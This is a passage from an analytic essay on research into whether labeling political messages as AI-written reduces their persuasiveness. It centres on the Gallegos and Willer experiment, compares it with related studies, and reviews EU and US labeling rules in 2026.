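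The planned VoteMate audit is the lab's most direct attempt to test neutrality. It will compare VoteMate with its competitors, but the project team includes VoteMate's chief executive and Ballotpedia's director of technology operations. A favorable result would be more convincing if researchers with no connection to either organization replicated it.

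## Policy: early action and the limits of labels

Willer has urged lawmakers to act early on AI persuasion but does not appear to have endorsed any specific law. In February 2023 he told Stanford HAI only that "we should get out in front of these issues". His co-author Hui Bai explicitly called for considering regulations but did not name any.

Acting early could mean funding research, requiring disclosure or banning some uses, and Willer did not choose among them. When he described the dangers to Walsh in November 2025, he again proposed no remedy. The closest he has come to a policy position is a July 2025 brief he wrote with six co-authors. It discusses authorship labels, which are notices of whether AI or a person wrote a message, and draws on his team's experiment on whether such labels make AI-written arguments less persuasive.

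### The labeling experiment

The experiment appears in Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, in *PNAS Nexus*. Isabel Gallegos, a Stanford computer scientist, is the first author and Willer the last. The team had reasons to expect an effect in either direction. A label might weaken a message, because people tend to trust human-written news and health messages more than AI-written ones, or strengthen it by suggesting technical expertise.

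OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message on each of four policies. One argued that colleges should pay their athletes, and another that geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is too risky. The researchers corrected factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for one of the policies from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their support again. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the message was by "an expert AI model", told another that it was by "a policy expert" and told a third nothing about the author.

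Of the people who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label). The 2025 preprint gave 94.6% as the combined figure, which the journal version corrects. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

Support moved by 9.74 points on average. That is larger than the effects in Willer's earlier persuasion study, but the numbers are not comparable because this experiment had no control group that read about an unrelated topic. Some of the shift may come from asking people the same question twice. All three groups were asked twice, so this should not distort the comparison between labels.

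| Comparison | Difference in the shift, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label minus no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus no label, leaving out people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI label minus human label, leaving out people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

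None of these differences is statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant difference in how accurate people thought the message was, how willing they were to share it, or how confident they were in their own view.

### What the null result rules out

This result can't prove that labels have no effect, but the confidence intervals show how large an effect the study could have missed. If an unlabeled message moves readers by 10 points, the first row of the table is consistent with a labeled message moving them by about 8 to 12. A label could easily have cut the effect by a tenth, but a cut of half would be very hard to reconcile with these data. The title's "does not reduce" is therefore a little too strong. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a small difference, and that even a small one could matter across a whole electorate.

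The possible effect is larger in the comparison with the human label, where an AI label could reduce a message's persuasive effect by up to 2.89 points, or about 30% of the average shift. Gallegos and colleagues consider the unlabeled group the better benchmark for policy, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabeled. That seems right for a new law. But if nearly everyone obeyed it, readers might start to treat a missing label as a sign of a human author, and the comparison with the human label would become more relevant.

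The last row of the table comes closest to showing an effect, but it calls for caution because the team dropped 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, and people who doubt a label may differ from those who accept it. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points (interval 0.46 to 5.80). Age was one of five characteristics the team examined, and the other four made no clear difference.

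The result may not hold for other labels, messages, topics or samples. Both labels claimed expertise, which a legally required notice would be unlikely to do. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and such arguments may persuade regardless of who wrote them. A label might weaken a moving first-person story more, since readers would learn that the narrator doesn't exist. The team chose topics on which few people have firm views, to give the messages a good chance of working, so the experiment offers little evidence about abortion or immigration. The sample also leaned left, with 49% Democrats and 20% Republicans (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*).

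Other research on labeling text is mixed but mostly points to small effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes. But the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this.

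### When people prefer to hear it from AI

Attributing a message to AI can even make people more receptive to it. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) tested this in *Receptive to AI*, a study that did not involve Willer. In four preregistered experiments, 2,116 people read arguments against their own position.

In the first two experiments, on universal healthcare, readers thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than another study participant or an expert on the topic. In the third, on vaccination, people were more receptive to the opposing argument, and more willing to share it and look for more, when told it came from an AI model rather than a social media influencer. The fourth, on gun control, compared an AI model with an advocacy group. People who thought AI had written the message felt slightly warmer toward the other side, averaging 40.5 on a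 "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.0 among those who thought an advocacy group had written it.

| | Gallegos and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Four policies that people seldom discuss | Healthcare, vaccination and gun control |
| Readers' prior views | Mostly weak, on either side | Opposed to the message |
| Human source | Policy expert | Study participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group |
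| Group with no named source | Yes | None reported |
| Main outcome | Change in support for the policy | Views of the source, receptiveness, feelings toward the other side |

The two sets of results mostly don't conflict, because being willing to hear an argument is different from accepting it. Someone can find ChatGPT's case against gun control fair and well informed but still favor gun control. Lu and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence of attitude change, but give no figures.

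The two studies seem to disagree only on willingness to share. Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage for the AI label, while Gallegos and colleagues found no significant difference. The human sources used for comparison may explain this. People who support gun control probably distrust an advocacy group that opposes it even before they read its message, but they have little reason to distrust a neutral "policy expert." Without a group that saw unlabeled messages, it is impossible to tell whether the AI label made people more willing to share or the influencer and advocacy group labels made them less willing.

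Labels that lawmakers intend as warnings could make people more open to AI-generated messages. Tormala told Walsh that the research "is agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so the same openness could help misinformation spread. The Debrief reports on a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### Telling readers the source

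A label can be used to tell readers who or what wrote a message and to weaken the message's influence. The experiment by Willer's team had discouraging results on influence, but the label did very well at telling readers the source. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought AI had written the text, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label.

There is a good case for labels simply because readers may want to know whether a real constituent wrote the letter in their local newspaper, even if its argument would persuade them either way. Labels could also matter more for a flood of posts than for a single message. Three hundred posts against a housing plan seem to come from many angry neighbors, and a label on each would tell readers that they may not. Gallegos and colleagues showed each participant one message, so they could not test this. However, anyone running a covert campaign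 will leave the labels off.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) conclude in the preprint, posted under the same title, that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring labels. Like the preprint, Stanford HAI's policy brief, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), does not oppose labels. It recommends that policymakers keep studying and debating disclosure rules, including how labels might help people decide what to read, but warns that labels "may be insufficient" on their own.

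### Labeling rules in late 2026

The European Union's rules come closest to covering the kind of text Willer's team studied. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required people and organizations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated content on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed or taken editorial control of. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), companies that provide AI systems must also add machine-readable marks to what their systems generate. They had until December 2 to do this for systems on the market before August.

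The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that political text counts as public-interest text and that the exception requires substantive human review rather than a quick glance. A campaign would therefore have to label posts that an AI agent published by itself, but not posts that its staff had properly checked. Both kinds of post could be equally persuasive, so the rule makes more sense as a way to hold someone responsible for the text than as a defense against persuasion.

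The United States has no federal equivalent. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on October 21, 2026, lists laws on election deepfakes in 33 states, though Hawaii's has since been struck down and Massachusetts's has expired. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and some prohibit certain deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley Rein.

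These laws mainly target fake images, recordings and videos. California's disclaimer applies to paid political ads with AI-generated or substantially altered images, audio or video, as Bainbridge and Norton (2026) explain in *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*, a memo for the state's campaign regulator. It doesn't cover AI-written arguments alone. New York's definition includes text, but only if the material looks or sounds indistinguishable from reality and depicts something that didn't happen, so it would not cover an ordinary argument for a carbon tax. *An Act to amend the election law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), a bill that failed, reprints the current wording. Tennessee's new law may reach further, because State and Federal Communications (2026) describes it as covering political ads made entirely or partly with generative AI.

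The null result for text is therefore a poor argument against most of the state laws. Labels do seem to work on images. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations and made people somewhat less willing to share the images. This makes sense because a photograph persuades by seeming to record a real event, and a label removes that impression, while an argument about drug imports doesn't depend on its author in the same way.

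In April 2025, Kuckuk (2025), of the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont lawmakers that research "isn't clear that disclosure labels work" and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. Vermont enacted its law the following March. A federal court struck down two broader California laws, one for violating the First Amendment and the other for conflicting with a federal statute. Bainbridge and Norton also worry that disclaimers would soon mean nothing to voters if every slightly edited ad carried one.

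### Alternatives to labels

The brief also suggests media literacy education and "deamplification", in which platforms show AI-generated content to fewer people. The preprint proposes adding cues about how trustworthy and reliable the content is. The team did not test any of these measures.

Media literacy has the most direct support. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment found one measure that worked consistently against AI-written falsehoods: giving people context before they see misleading content. This context can be a short explanation of how AI generates text, a reminder that it makes mistakes or a prompt to think about accuracy. The measure offers less protection against a large volume of accurate but one-sided messages.

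Cues about trustworthiness can reduce persuasion by more than the authorship labels did. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. But the chatbot was trying to correct misconceptions, so the warning helped false beliefs persist. The warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally. A useful cue would have to separate reliable messages from unreliable ones, which is much harder than labeling them as AI-written.

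Only indirect evidence supports deamplification. If reach limits mass persuasion more than argument quality does, showing AI-written posts to fewer people should reduce their influence more than labeling them would. But a platform would first have to identify AI-written text, and the people it most needs to catch have a strong incentive to remove any identifying marks. It would also have to decide whether to limit the reach of an honest campaign's AI-assisted posts along with posts from fake accounts. The brief does not say who should make that decision.
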